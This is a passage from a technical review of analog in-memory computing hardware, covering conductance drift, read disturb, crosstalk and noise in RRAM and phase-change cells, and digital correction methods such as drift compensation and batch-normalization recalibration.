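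The model is based on a small array of 32 cells, which Falcone and colleagues measured at room temperature. The cells are unusual because each has a layer of conductive metal oxide on top of the hafnium oxide. Their filaments change little after forming, and pulses instead move vacancies within a dome-shaped region of the added layer. This may be why the cells' relaxation did not depend on the stored level. Because it did not, they could follow a single level, 50 µS, for a week and extend the fitted line to ten years, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations.

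The new cells are much more stable than NeuRRAM's, but relaxation still makes carefully programmed conductances less precise. Falcone and colleagues used an average of 89 pulses per cell to bring the conductance within 0.2 per cent of its target, which kept the standard deviation below 0.1 µS. About ten minutes later, it had risen to 0.6 µS.

The sign error and the choice of device both matter to anyone who relies on such simulations. In Dong and colleagues' simulation, the image classifier ResNet-20 starts at 68.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph test with 100 classes, and falls to 35.2 per cent after a day and 12.9 per cent after a year. The language model BERT falls only from 90.1 to 89.1 per cent in a year on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

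If Dong and colleagues' program follows the printed equation, its average device drifts in the wrong direction. This would hardly matter with differential pairs, but it could change the result with one device per weight. They also multiply each conductance by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, which IBM's model does not include. That factor alone does little harm, since the same classifier still reaches 68.7 per cent accuracy one second after programming.

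Like the emulator of Petropoulos and colleagues, the formula describes a population of devices. The simulator draws new random numbers each time a user requests the conductances at a later time, so a device's conductance may have risen after an hour but fallen after a day. This is enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to show whether one particular network keeps its weights or outputs.

### Telegraph noise

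RRAM cells also show random telegraph noise, the sudden jumps in conductance between a few values that Walfort and colleagues saw in small volumes of glass. In RRAM, the usual explanation is that a defect near the current path captures an electron, whose charge hinders the current and lowers the conductance. When the defect releases the electron, the conductance returns to its earlier value. A single defect thus makes the cell switch between two values at random moments, and several defects produce more values.

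The same captured electron matters more in a thin filament than in a thick one. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) therefore models the relative size of the noise as

σ = σ_0 (G/G_0)^−p

where σ_0 is the relative noise at a reference conductance G_0, and p sets how fast the noise grows as the conductance falls.

IBM's model combines telegraph noise and 1/f noise in one term. For one-microsecond reads a day after programming, it gives a standard deviation of 0.14 µS at a conductance of 10 µS (1.4 per cent of the stored value) and 0.23 µS at 50 µS (0.5 per cent). These fluctuations are smaller than the relaxation, and they reverse.

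### How many small reads make a partial write

Reading a cell applies a voltage, which biases this random motion in one direction. A vacancy in the oxide carries a positive charge and must cross an energy barrier to hop to the next site. *Impact of Read Disturb on Multilevel RRAM based Inference Engine* (Shim, Luo and colleagues, 2020) models this with a barrier of 0.8 eV and a hop of 0.25 nanometres. Without a voltage, vacancies are equally likely to hop left or right, so they only diffuse.

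A voltage lowers the energy barrier to hops in one direction and raises it in the other. Suppose that 0.3 V falls across a gap one nanometre wide. For a hop of 0.25 nanometres, the two barriers then differ by 75 meV, about three times kT at room temperature, so hops with the field become about 18 times as frequent as hops against it. At 0.6 V the ratio is over 300.

If the read voltage has the same polarity as a set pulse, these hops narrow the gap or thicken the filament. One short read causes no measurable change in most cells. But nothing moves the vacancies back when the voltage ends, so the next read starts from the new arrangement. Enough reads act like a weak set pulse and raise the conductance. If the cell is the plus device of a pair, this increases the synapse's weight even though the write circuits are off throughout.

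The process that changes a cell's conductance has no threshold voltage below which it stops. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes read disturb as an extrapolation of ordinary set and reset behaviour to lower voltages. A low voltage makes the change much slower, so the practical question is how many reads a cell can undergo before the change matters.

### The measurements of 2020

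Shim and colleagues measured this on a test chip with 256 × 256 hafnium-oxide cells, made in a 90-nanometre process. Each cell stored two bits as one of four levels. They applied read voltages of 0.3 to 0.7 V for up to half a second in total, equivalent to 50 million 10-nanosecond reads. They found two kinds of change.

Cells at the lowest level have a gap in the filament, and reading makes the filament grow vertically into it. As the gap narrows, the field across it strengthens and speeds up the growth. The resistance therefore stays nearly constant for a while and then drops abruptly. The drop came sooner in cells that started with a lower resistance, and so presumably a narrower gap.

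At the other three levels, the filament already bridges the oxide, and reading makes it grow sideways. It grows gradually and stops at about the same width whatever the starting level, so long reading erases the differences between the levels. In the fitted model, the radius of the filament's upper end grows from 6.4, 12.0 or 17.8 nanometres to 19.0 nanometres, while the lower end keeps its width. The conductance of a filament shaped like a cut-off cone is proportional to the radius of each end. Reading can therefore roughly triple the conductance of the lowest of these three levels, but can raise that of the middle one by almost 60 per cent and that of the highest by only 7 per cent.

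The effect depends steeply on voltage. In the same model, the sideways growth stops about 30 times sooner for every additional 0.1 V, and more than 700,000 times sooner at 0.7 V than at 0.3 V.

Shim and colleagues then simulated VGG-8, an eight-layer network, on CIFAR-10. With the drift measured at 0.3 V, the network kept its original accuracy of 91.72 per cent for 20 million reads. At higher voltages it lost accuracy, mainly because of the two intermediate levels. They concluded that the read voltage should be 0.3 V or less. However, a lower voltage produces smaller differences in the output, which are harder for the converter at the foot of the column to distinguish.

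Twenty million reads, which add up to 0.2 seconds under voltage, is a small number for a working chip. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions of an image, up to 1,024 for a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image. If the chip stores such a layer once and reads it for every position, it reaches 20 million reads after about 20,000 images. The 2020 experiment shows that these cells tolerate 20 million reads at 0.3 V, but it does not show how they behave after a year of use.

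### Newer measurements

Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory*, tested a 40-nanometre chip. At 0.3 V, the highest read voltage they normally use, the resistance shifted very little in 250 seconds, whereas the earlier result covered only 0.2 seconds. Their reads, like those of 2020, resemble a weak set pulse. Cells with low conductance shifted most, while those with high conductance stayed nearly stable.

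Wei and colleagues saw a clear effect on a network only under much harsher conditions. They applied 1.3 V in ten rounds of 50,000 pulses and put the measured shifts into a simulation of VGG-8, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87 to 66 per cent. The result shows how such shifts affect a network, but it is weak evidence about ordinary reading, because 1.3 V is in the range NeuRRAM uses for writing. The cells also stored only two levels, so the test did not include the intermediate levels that had caused most of the problems in 2020.

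Pelke, Staudigl and colleagues (2024), in *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars*, compared positive reads, which have the polarity of a set pulse, with negative reads, which have that of a reset pulse. They programmed the hafnium-oxide cells of a 12 × 7 crossbar alternately to high and low conductance, read them 100 times after each write, and repeated this 50 times for each of ten voltages between −0.3 and +0.3 V. In the less stable cells, fewer than ten positive reads could switch the low-conductance state to the high one. The two states overlapped considerably after ten positive reads but were still distinguishable after 50 negative reads.

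These cells failed at voltages that the other two experiments found safe. Wear is a likely reason, since repeated programming damages the oxide in this type of cell. Pelke and colleagues found that some cells lost a stable low-conductance state after about 100 cycles, while others kept one after 10,000. The *Roadmap* cites an extrapolation that the low-conductance state should survive years of reading at up to 0.35 V. That may hold for a healthy cell, but some of the thousands of cells in a crossbar are weak, and a read voltage that is safe for the typical cell can still change their conductance.

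Reading in the reset direction slows the harmful change, but it can also cause a different one by pulling vacancies out of a conducting filament. *Simulation of read-disturb-induced inference accuracy degradation in an RRAM-based neuromorphic circuit* (Jiang, Hsu and Wang, 2022) models this kind of circuit with negative-voltage reads. The model still had to account for conductance changes after repeated inference, and the paper examines how the loss of accuracy depends on the read voltage and on the conductance range that stores the weights. Some engineers alternate the read polarity so that the two effects partly cancel.

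Few experiments read devices as many times as real use would. The 25-hour test in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, for example, included 45,000 reads per device. This is useful for studying ageing under light use, but a busy crossbar could make that many reads in less than a second.

### When reading and relaxation act together

A working array relaxes while it is being read. He and colleagues found that the two processes opposed each other. Their chip read single cells at 0.2 V, but during multiplication the voltage across the cells rose to between 0.4 and 0.6 V, high enough to disturb them. Arrays that performed multiplications lost less conductance on average than arrays that only rested, because the reads raised the conductance while relaxation lowered it.

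To test this explanation, they ran one array every three hours and another every twelve. In both, the conducting levels lost less conductance than in arrays that had run less often. After about 150 hours, simulated accuracy had fallen from 87.18 to 71.12 per cent with data from the first array and from 87.49 to 58.81 per cent with data from the second. The smaller loss with the array that ran more often fits the explanation, but the chips may also have differed for other reasons, and there were only three. The balance between relaxation and reads is also temporary, because relaxation had largely stopped after 80 hours, while reads keep changing the conductance for as long as the array is in use.

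The conductances of a frozen array thus depend on how much it has been used, and may also depend on the inputs it has processed. A row whose input is zero receives no read voltage, so its cells are not disturbed, while cells in a row with frequent or large inputs are disturbed more. Two chips that start with identical conductances but process different data could therefore end up with different weights.

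Which weights grow also depends on the pair of devices. A positive weight can have its plus device at an intermediate conductance and its minus device near zero. Reads in the set direction then gradually raise the plus device's conductance, and the weight increases. If the gap in the minus device later closes, that device's conductance jumps, and the weight drops sharply or even changes sign. For a negative weight the directions reverse, so reading first makes it more negative and may then raise it abruptly.

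### Why small errors add up along a column

In a digital memory whose levels lie 30 µS apart, a cell that gains 0.5 µS still reads correctly, and an error-correcting code can fix the errors from the few cells that shift into the next level.

A crossbar column sums the errors of its cells along with their currents. If all 128 cells of a column receive the same input and each has gained 0.5 µS, the column's total conductance is 64 µS too high, which is more than two levels. No single cell has left its level, so an error-correcting code designed for stored values would detect no error.

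The error in the summed conductance depends on the direction of each cell's error as well as its size. If each of the 128 cells had moved by about 0.5 µS at random, up or down, most of the errors would cancel, and the typical error of the sum would be √128 × 0.5, or about 6 µS. Random relaxation and telegraph noise behave roughly like this. Reads of one polarity push many cells the same way, so the error of the sum grows in proportion to the number of cells instead of its square root.

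Differential pairs cancel the shift that both columns share. They help less when the devices in the two columns start at different levels, because reading then shifts those devices by different amounts. Inputs of different sizes further complicate the sum, because each error is weighted by the voltage on its row.

### Cells that nobody addressed

Writing to one cell can change other cells on the same row or column wire. In an array without transistors, a common way to program a cell is to apply half the write voltage to its row and the other half, with opposite sign, to its column. Only the chosen cell receives the full voltage, but every other cell on those two wires receives half.

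Programming one cell can change the conductance of cells that have already been tuned. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) reports changes of up to 60 µS in a titanium-oxide crossbar, six times the lowest conductance that stored a weight. The programmer tuned the cells one after another, so cells tuned early were exposed to disturbance from all later pulses, while the last cell had none. Reset took more pulses than set, so the cells received more disturbance of negative polarity. Some cells were also much more sensitive than others.

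A transistor beside each cell largely prevents this. In the array of Erfanijazi and colleagues, the controller switches on the transistors of only one column at a time. Between operations, it turns off every transistor so that brief voltage spikes on the wires do not change the cells. The transistors make the array larger, which is why some designers still prefer crossbars without them. In such crossbars, part of the voltage can also reach neighbouring cells during reading, through indirect paths along the shared wires.

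Current heats the filament of the cell it flows through, and the heat also reaches neighbouring cells through the metal wires and the insulator. *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in RRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays* (2023) examines this effect in arrays without transistors. Vacancies hop more often in a warmer cell. With the 0.8 eV barrier that Shim and colleagues use, warming a cell from 300 to 330 kelvin makes hops about 17 times as frequent. Heat alone only speeds up relaxation, but if a warm cell also receives part of a voltage, its conductance changes faster in the direction that voltage drives it.

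Such disturbance can also be the result of a deliberate attack, as Staudigl (2025), in *Towards trustworthy neuromorphic computing*, demonstrates.

Programming causes the strongest of these disturbances because it uses the highest voltages and currents. Freezing the network stops the disturbances from programming, but in an array without transistors, later rewriting a few stray weights exposes the other cells on the same wires to them again.

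## The view that no weight is fixed, because every read also writes

Read-disturb experiments show how much particular cells change at particular voltages. Rivera-Sierra and colleagues claim more generally that a memristor has no weight apart from a way of reading it, and that reading pushes the device towards a different state. If they are right, nobody can use a memristor network and keep it completely frozen.

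### State, signal and weight

Their argument separates three things that people tend to group together as the "weight". The state is the physical arrangement inside the device, such as the positions of the vacancies in a filament. A model summarizes this state in one or more numbers x. The signal is what an instrument measures, usually a current. The weight is a number calculated from the signal, for example by dividing the current by the read voltage. This number depends on the read protocol, which sets the voltage, its duration, the timing of the measurement and any averaging.

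One state can therefore give several weights. In *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors*, Kim, Pershin and colleagues (2019) model the insulating part of tantalum-oxide cells as having a conductance of 7.2 exp(4.7√V) µS, with V in volts. In this model, a cell with no conducting channel has a conductance of 32 µS at 0.1 V and 94 µS at 0.3 V, although nothing inside it has moved. A list of such a chip's weights means little without the read voltage.

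For a memristor with two terminals, Rivera-Sierra and colleagues write

dx/dt = (x_eq(u) − x)/τ(u)

I = G(x)u

Here u is the applied voltage, and x_eq(u) is the state towards which that voltage drives the device. The time constant τ(u) is the time the state takes to cover 63 per cent of the distance to x_eq(u). The second equation is Ohm's law with a conductance G that depends on the state.

The argument depends on the voltage u appearing in both equations. A small change in the state x alters the current by u × dG/dx per unit of x. At zero voltage this is zero, so the state can't be read. Any other voltage makes the state readable, but it also changes x_eq and so moves the state, which makes every read a weak write.

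The one exception the equation allows is a device whose state already equals x_eq(u), which does not change while it is read at voltage u. But identical devices read at the same voltage all move toward the same x_eq, so an array that had reached that state would have lost the differences between devices that store the network's weights. Shim and colleagues saw something similar when prolonged reading brought filaments that started at three different levels to about the same width.

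### A million reads

In the simulations by Rivera-Sierra and colleagues, conductance runs from 10 µS at x = 0 to 4,000 µS at x = 1. With no voltage, x settles at 0.119, which gives 486 µS. A read voltage of 50 millivolts (mV) drives x towards 0.269, or 1,083 µS. A read of length t moves x a fraction 1 − exp(−t/τ) of the way from its current value to 0.269.

Each read lasts 10 milliseconds, and τ is 0.3 seconds. The first read therefore covers 3.3 per cent of the distance and raises the conductance by 20 µS. The table compares this with two longer time constants, for a device that starts at 486 µS and is read repeatedly without pause.

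| τ at the read voltage | Change after one read | Change after a million reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | +20 µS | +597 µS (123%) |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | +0.000006 µS | +5.9 µS (1.2%) |
| 10 years | +0.00000002 µS | +0.02 µS (0.004%) |

A million such reads add up to 10,000 seconds under voltage, a little under three hours. In this model only the total time under voltage matters, so a billion reads of 10 microseconds would have the same effect. With the short τ, the weight moves most of the way to its new value after a few dozen reads. With a τ of 12 days, no instrument could detect the effect of one read, but a million reads change the weight by more than 1 per cent.

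Pauses between reads let the state move back. In the simulation, the device is read every 100 milliseconds and is under voltage for a tenth of the time. If the reads continued indefinitely, the state would settle about a tenth of the way to its new target, and the conductance would be 60 µS (12 per cent) above its resting value. The conductance would settle higher on a chip with more frequent reads.

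These numbers come from a model whose τ is too short for a usable weight memory. The simulation uses the same τ at every voltage, so any programmed state would fade within about a second even if nobody read it. A single τ also cannot reproduce the relaxation of real oxide cells, which follows the logarithm of time. The equation gives good reason to think that reads move the state, but the size of the movement has to come from measurements.

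### States that a conductance check misses

A complete description of a device's state, together with the future inputs, must be enough to predict how the device will respond. If two devices have the same conductance but respond differently to the same later voltage, the conductance leaves out part of the state. Rivera-Sierra and colleagues call the missing part hidden.

Lohn, Mickel and colleagues (2014), in *Degenerate Resistive Switching and Ultrahigh Density Storage in Resistive Memory*, deliberately produced hidden states in tantalum-oxide cells. A positive current set the radius of the filament, and a negative voltage then drew vacancies out of it, which lowered its conductivity. A wide filament with low conductivity can have the same resistance as a narrow one with high conductivity. The wide filament loses heat to the electrodes more easily, so it needs more power to start changing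 resistance.

They tested this by raising the power in steps while measuring the resistance. Cells with equal resistance began to change at clearly different powers, which mostly matched the powers used to prepare them. In a single device, they set about 100 distinguishable combinations of resistance and switching power, though an ordinary read returns only the resistance.

Other hidden differences affect noise. Rivera-Sierra and colleagues cite measurements on hafnium-oxide memristors in which incomplete conducting channels lie beside the main filament. Two such devices can have the same average conductance while one fluctuates more, a difference that can be detected from the statistics of many reads but not from a single read.

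The choice of read voltage can also hide a difference between stored states. In a simulation of a transistor that is written through its gate and read through its channel, three write pulses and twelve write pulses left different amounts of stored charge. The two states gave the same current at one channel voltage but different currents at another.

If an inspector finds every conductance unchanged, the stored weights are therefore the same under one read protocol. The devices' physical states may still have changed, and the devices may later drift or respond to disturbance differently. It is less clear how much this matters in normal use. Lohn and colleagues compared their cells at powers high enough to switch them, which does not show that the same cells would age differently under small read voltages.

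### Inference that undoes its own effect

Heidema, van Waarde and Besselink (2025), in *Learning in Memristive Neural Networks*, reach a similar starting point from circuit theory. In their model, the conductance W depends only on the flux φ, which is the voltage added up over time:

dφ/dt = V

I = W(φ)V

Any input voltage changes the flux and therefore the conductance. After an input, the circuit holds different weights and so implements a different network. The change also affects the output for that same input, because the weights are changing while the signal passes through the layers.

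Their solution is to apply each input with its sign reversed for one unit of time, then with its proper sign for two units, then reversed again for one. The voltage adds up to zero halfway through and again at the end, so every device is back at its original conductance at both points. The operator measures the output at the halfway point because the input has its proper sign then.

For example, one of their simulated devices has a conductance of 2 + arctan φ in arbitrary units. If it starts at 2 and receives an input of size 1 in blocks of five time units, its conductance falls to 0.63, returns to 2 for the measurement, rises to 3.37 and ends at 2. The weight varies more than fivefold during a single inference, but the answer is the same as the original weight would give.

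The method also works for later layers if reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output, because each layer then passes on a signal with the same symmetry. This excludes the common units that pass on only positive sums. Heidema and colleagues simulated a network with 784 inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The circuit and the software network it copied each recognized about 88 per cent of them.

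They accept that reading changes the weights but show that, for an ideal device, the right input signal can reverse the change. Their model has no noise or relaxation, and it requires a device whose state depends only on the total of the voltage over time. *A simple test for ideal memristors* (2018) proposes a test of an equivalent property. The experimenter connects the device in series with a capacitor and applies a voltage pulse. When the capacitor's charge has returned to its initial value, no net charge has passed through the device, so an ideal memristor must be back at its initial resistance.

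Kim and colleagues ran more than 60 such tests on copper–silicon-oxide cells and two commercial types. In most tests of the commercial cells, the resistance ended more than 10 per cent from where it began. In one test with a 1 V pulse, a copper cell's resistance fell from 53 to 19.5 kΩ. Kim and colleagues conclude that no resistance-switching memory is an ideal memristor. That goes further than their experiments, which covered only cells with metal filaments; for oxide cells they relied on a model. Even so, the exact cancellation that Heidema and colleagues prove is unlikely to hold in real hardware.

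The state equation of Rivera-Sierra and colleagues, with their settings, predicts that a device at rest moves only about half as far under −50 mV as under +50 mV in the same short time. The three-block signal would therefore also fail here, leaving about half of the positive change in place.

### The engineers' reply

Engineers who rely on non-destructive reads can accept the state equation but dispute the size of τ at low voltage. The copper cell that switched at 1 V still measured 53 kΩ after a test at 0.4 V. In *Picosecond Multilevel Resistive Switching in Tantalum Oxide Thin Films* (2020), switching time varied over about 15 orders of magnitude with pulse voltage. If the fastest switch took 100 picoseconds, the slowest would take a little over a day.

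Heat helps explain this range. Lohn and colleagues describe resistive memory as switching only when the current heats the filament. At a fixed resistance, a 0.2 V read delivers one thirty-sixth of the power of a 1.2 V write pulse, so the filament stays much cooler.

*Resistance switching devices based on amorphous insulator-metal thin films* (2014) cites a calculation by Schroeder and colleagues for electronic memories in which one energy barrier controls both storage and writing. The barrier cannot be high enough to keep data for ten years and also low enough for writing with pulses of 100 nanoseconds at 1 V or less. The paper claims to avoid this limit with a barrier that changes during programming.

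The required τ depends on how the device is used. Suppose the device in the example has read noise of 1 per cent, or about 5 µS, and spends a tenth of each year under the read voltage. To keep the change below the noise for one year, τ at that voltage must exceed about 12 years. A ten-year retention test on an unread device would not show whether it does, because the test measures τ at zero voltage.

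Single-cell noise is also too generous a limit, because shifts shared by the cells in a column add up faster than their independent noise. For a column of 128 equal cells with the same input, τ would have to be about 140 years. The engineers' reply can still be right, but "below read noise" should refer to the column's output.

### A measurement that would decide

To settle whether reading changes the weights in a given type of device, an experimenter needs two groups of cells programmed to the same levels at the same time. One group is read as many times as it would be in service, at the operating voltage, polarity and temperature. The other stays at zero voltage, except for a few reads that both groups receive at the start and end to measure how much each has changed. Both groups relax, so the difference between their changes is the effect of reading.

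If the difference stays within the tolerance even for the weakest cells, the engineers are right about that device under those conditions. The weak writes matter in practice if the difference grows with the number of reads until it exceeds the tolerance. Rivera-Sierra and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence when they say reports should show that the state survives the required number of reads. For a device that spends a tenth of its time under voltage, about five weeks of continuous reading can stand in for a year of service.

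Tests run faster at higher voltages. In *Rapid Prediction of RRAM RESET-State Disturb by Ramped Voltage Stress*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2012) steadily raised the voltage on cells in the low-conductance state and got the same statistics and voltage dependence as with the slower method of holding the voltage constant.

The experimenter must then extrapolate to the read voltage, and the result depends on the assumed law. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Model and Rapid Prediction of RRAM SET Speed–Disturb Dilemma*, use a power law, whereas *Picosecond Time-Scale Resistive Switching Monitored in Real-Time* (2022) describes exponential dependence as classical. If a cell switches after 1 second at 1 V and after 100 seconds at 0.8 V, the exponential law predicts that it will switch after nearly four months at 0.3 V, while the power law predicts about 2,000 years. An accelerated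 test therefore needs at least one long run near the operating voltage to show which law applies.

Checking hidden states requires additional measurements, such as the noise over many reads and the conductance at a second voltage. The switching power that Lohn and colleagues measured is harder to check in a frozen network, because finding it requires raising the power until the resistance starts to change.

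## The view that the change can be corrected outside the array

When time or a read changes a weight, some engineers leave the conductance alone and change the arithmetic that follows. A crossbar sends its results through a converter to a digital circuit, which already scales them, adds constants and applies the network's nonlinear functions, so a few more multiplications there add little work. When the conductances have drifted, the operator measures the effect on the outputs and adjusts numbers in the digital circuit to undo it.

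Correction outside the array is meant to restore the original outputs or, failing that, the original performance, even though the weights themselves have changed. It works better when more of the drift is common to all the devices.

### One factor for a whole crossbar

The simplest correction is global drift compensation. The experimenters with the spiking network multiplied every conductance by a fixed power of the elapsed time. Global drift compensation instead measures the factor on the chip. In the version that Joshi and colleagues describe, it takes four steps:

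1. After programming, the chip adds up the known conductances of a set of columns, multiplies the sum by a calibration voltage V_cal and stores the result. This is the current that the columns should deliver when every row receives V_cal.
2. Later, while the array is idle, the chip applies V_cal to all rows and measures the total current of the same columns.
3. It divides the measured current by the stored one:

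   α = (I_1 + I_2 + … + I_L) / (V_cal × sum of all G(t0))

4. Until the next calibration, the digital circuit multiplies every output of the crossbar by 1/α.

If α is 0.6, the devices have kept 60 per cent of their conductance on average. The procedure needs neither a clock nor a value for the drift exponent, because it measures α on the devices. If the network already scales its outputs, the procedure also adds no work during inference, because the circuit can combine the correction and the existing scaling into one factor.

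One factor cannot undo unequal drift, however. Suppose that the three devices from the earlier example, which start at 10 µS with exponents of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, share a column. After a day, the correction gives these values:

| Drift exponent | Conductance after a day (µS) | Value after correction (µS) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.22 | 11.67 | +17% |
| 0.06 | 6.13 | 9.91 | −1% |
| 0.08 | 5.21 | 8.42 | −16% |
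| Sum | 18.56 | 30.00 | 0% |

Here α is 18.56/30, or 0.62. Dividing by α restores the sum exactly, but two of the three weights are still wrong by about a sixth.

The correction factor is exact when all rows receive the same voltage, as in the calibration, but only approximate for other inputs. If all three rows receive 0.1 V, the column should deliver 3 µA, and after the correction it does. If only the first row receives 0.3 V and the others receive none, the column should still deliver 3 µA, but the corrected output is 3.5 µA. If only the third row receives 0.3 V, the corrected output is 2.5 µA. In a column of several hundred devices, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so the typical error is smaller.

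More frequent calibration does not help, because α is already correct for the sum. After a year, the three errors are +29, −3 and −26 per cent.

Multiplying the output also cannot restore a lost signal. At an exponent of 0.06, the array delivers 43 per cent of its original current after a year. The digital circuit must then multiply the output by 2.3, which enlarges the converter's noise by the same factor. A signal that originally spanned all 256 steps of an 8-bit converter spans only about 110 after the year.

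### Training a network to tolerate wrong weights

A single correction factor leaves errors in the individual weights, so engineers usually make the network tolerant of such errors before they freeze it. They use noise-injection training, also called hardware-aware training.

Joshi and colleagues start from a network trained in the ordinary way. At each further training step, their software adds a new random number to every weight and runs a batch of images through the perturbed network. It then calculates the weight changes that would reduce the error and applies them to the clean weights. The random numbers have a standard deviation of 3.8 per cent of the largest weight in the layer, which matches a typical error just after programming of 0.94 µS on a scale of 25 µS. After every step, the software also cuts back any weight larger than twice the standard deviation of its layer, because one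 very large weight would increase the noise on all the others.

Adding noise to the weights during training favours settings whose neighbours work almost as well, because a network that works only at one exact setting performs badly under the noise. In simulations with noise of up to 5 per cent in both training and use, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a point of the original. The noise does not have to match the hardware's closely. Adding noise only to the training images also made the network more tolerant of wrong weights, although networks trained with weight noise kept their accuracy longer as the devices drifted.

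The method works better for some networks than for others. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, applied it to eleven networks for images, speech and text, the largest with 108 million parameters. They simulated the array with a model fitted to phase-change hardware. They measured accuracy on a scale from random guessing (0 per cent) to the original digital network (100 per cent) and set a target of more than 99 per cent. After at least an hour of simulated drift, five of the eleven networks met this target.

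When Rasch and colleagues adjusted only the digital scaling and kept the weights from ordinary training, almost none of the networks met the accuracy standard. The error rate of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, rose from 25.6 to 47.4 per cent after an hour and 59.8 per cent after a year. The error rate of a recurrent speech recognizer, which feeds its own earlier results back in, rose only from 14.1 to 16.3 per cent in a year. Recurrent networks were generally the most robust, and convolutional networks, the type used in most image classifiers, were much less robust.

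Dong and colleagues object that the noise level is fixed during training, whereas the error from drift keeps growing. They argue that a network trained for the errors of the first hours fails after years, and that one trained for the errors of later years performs poorly early on, when errors are small. The first point is sound, but the second fits less well with simulations by Joshi and colleagues, in which networks trained with somewhat more noise than was later present usually did as well as networks trained with the right amount. Training itself began to suffer only when the noise exceeded about 8 per cent.

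### The ResNet-32 experiment

In the best-documented test of these corrections, from 2020, Joshi and colleagues retrained ResNet-32, a convolutional network with 34 layers of weights, with injected noise of 3.8 per cent. They then programmed each of its 361,722 weights into a pair of phase-change devices on an IBM test chip. The original network classified 93.87 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly on a digital computer.

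Software, rather than the chip, ran the network and applied the corrections. It used conductances that the experimenters had measured device by device at set times over a day. The drift, noise and faulty devices were therefore real, but the experiment did not include the addition of currents along a column or the converter errors that come with it.

Twenty-five seconds after programming, the accuracy was 93.75 per cent. Without any correction, it fell to 10 per cent, the level of guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. A device with the average exponent of 0.06 still has 80 per cent of its conductance at that point, but the loss compounds from layer to layer. If ten successive layers each pass on 80 per cent of the signal, only 11 per cent remains at the end. The real calculation is more complicated because the shortcuts in ResNet-32 carry some signals past the weights, but Joshi and colleagues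 also attribute the collapse to the shrinking weights, which kept signals from spreading properly through the network.

Global drift compensation, with one correction factor per layer measured again before each test, removed nearly all the accuracy loss and kept accuracy above 92.6 per cent for the whole day. The researchers used a computer model of the devices to separate the two causes of the remaining loss. Unequal drift caused a steady decline, and 1/f noise caused random fluctuations around it.

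### Recalibrating the batch normalization

To recover more of the accuracy, Joshi and colleagues used a part of the network called batch normalization. It follows most layers and keeps their outputs in a standard range. For an output x of one channel (one of the features that a convolutional layer computes), it calculates

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the training images, and γ and β are numbers that the network has learned. In ordinary use all four stay fixed. When the conductances drift, however, the actual mean and standard deviation move away from the stored μ and σ.

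Joshi and colleagues corrected for drift by re-measuring the mean and variance used in batch normalisation. They sent 2,600 training images through the network in 13 batches of 200, and after each batch the software moved the stored mean and variance 28 per cent of the way towards those of the batch. After all 13 batches, the original values contributed only 1.5 per cent. The learned scale and shift, γ and β, were not changed, because that would have meant retraining the network on the drifted devices.

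With this recalibration, the accuracy stayed above 93.5 per cent for the day, 0.9 points better than with one factor per layer, because each channel has its own scale and offset. If the devices in one column drift faster than average, the column's output shrinks more, but its measured σ shrinks too, so dividing by σ compensates.

The weights within the column remain wrong after recalibration. For the three devices in the example above, with independent inputs of equal variance, recalibration would multiply the output by 1.60, compared with 1.62 for global drift compensation. The weight errors would be +16, −2 and −17 per cent, nearly the same as with global drift compensation.

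Results for longer periods come from the computer model, which was checked against one day of measurements. It predicts that after a year, recalibration will be 1.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a single factor. For ResNet-34, whose 21.8 million weights were too many for the chip, it predicts a 7-point advantage on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes. If the first and last layers remain digital, the simulated accuracy starts at 71.9 per cent and stays above 71 per cent for the year.

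Recalibration has practical limits. The operator has to keep suitable images and periodically run them through the network. The network must also have batch normalization, which the transformers behind today's language models generally lack. Dong and colleagues point out that engineers often merge batch normalization into the weights of the preceding layer to save computation. After that, no separate μ and σ remain to adjust.

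### Measurements on a complete chip

The 2020 experiment did not show how the corrections would work when a chip does the multiplication itself. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) partly answered this in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*. Their IBM chip has 64 crossbars, called cores, each holding up to 256 × 256 weights. Each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. Digital circuits on the chip do the batch normalization and most other steps.

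To measure the accuracy of a single multiplication, the researchers programmed a random matrix into each core, sent in 2,048 random inputs and compared the outputs with the exact results. They then calculated the matrix that best fit the outputs. The difference between this matrix and the intended one is the error in the weights. The remaining error in the outputs came from other sources, such as read noise and the converters.

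The weight error kept growing even though the researchers rescaled each core's output to compensate for average drift. Like Joshi and colleagues, they attribute the growth to unequal drift. Error from other sources shrank slightly, probably because the weaker currents used a smaller, more linear part of the converters' range. Overall, the multiplications were about as precise as those of a digital circuit with 3- to 4-bit weights.

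On CIFAR-10 the chip reached 92.81 per cent accuracy with ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-32, running almost entirely on analog hardware. The same network in software reached 93.67 per cent. These results show that the approach works on a real chip soon after programming. The growing error after compensation matters more for the question of freezing, because it confirms on working crossbars that one factor per core corrects only the shared part of the drift.

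### Corrections prepared in advance

Recalibration depends on new measurements in service. VeRA+, the method that Dong and colleagues propose for resistive memory, replaces them with a timetable. The drifting weights stay in the analog array, and a small digital circuit beside it adds a correction to each layer's output:

correction = b ⊙ (B (d ⊙ (A x)))

Here x is the input, A and B are fixed random matrices, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the smallest version, A reduces the whole input to a single number, which d scales. B then spreads the result over the outputs, and b scales each one. Only b and d depend on the age of the chip.

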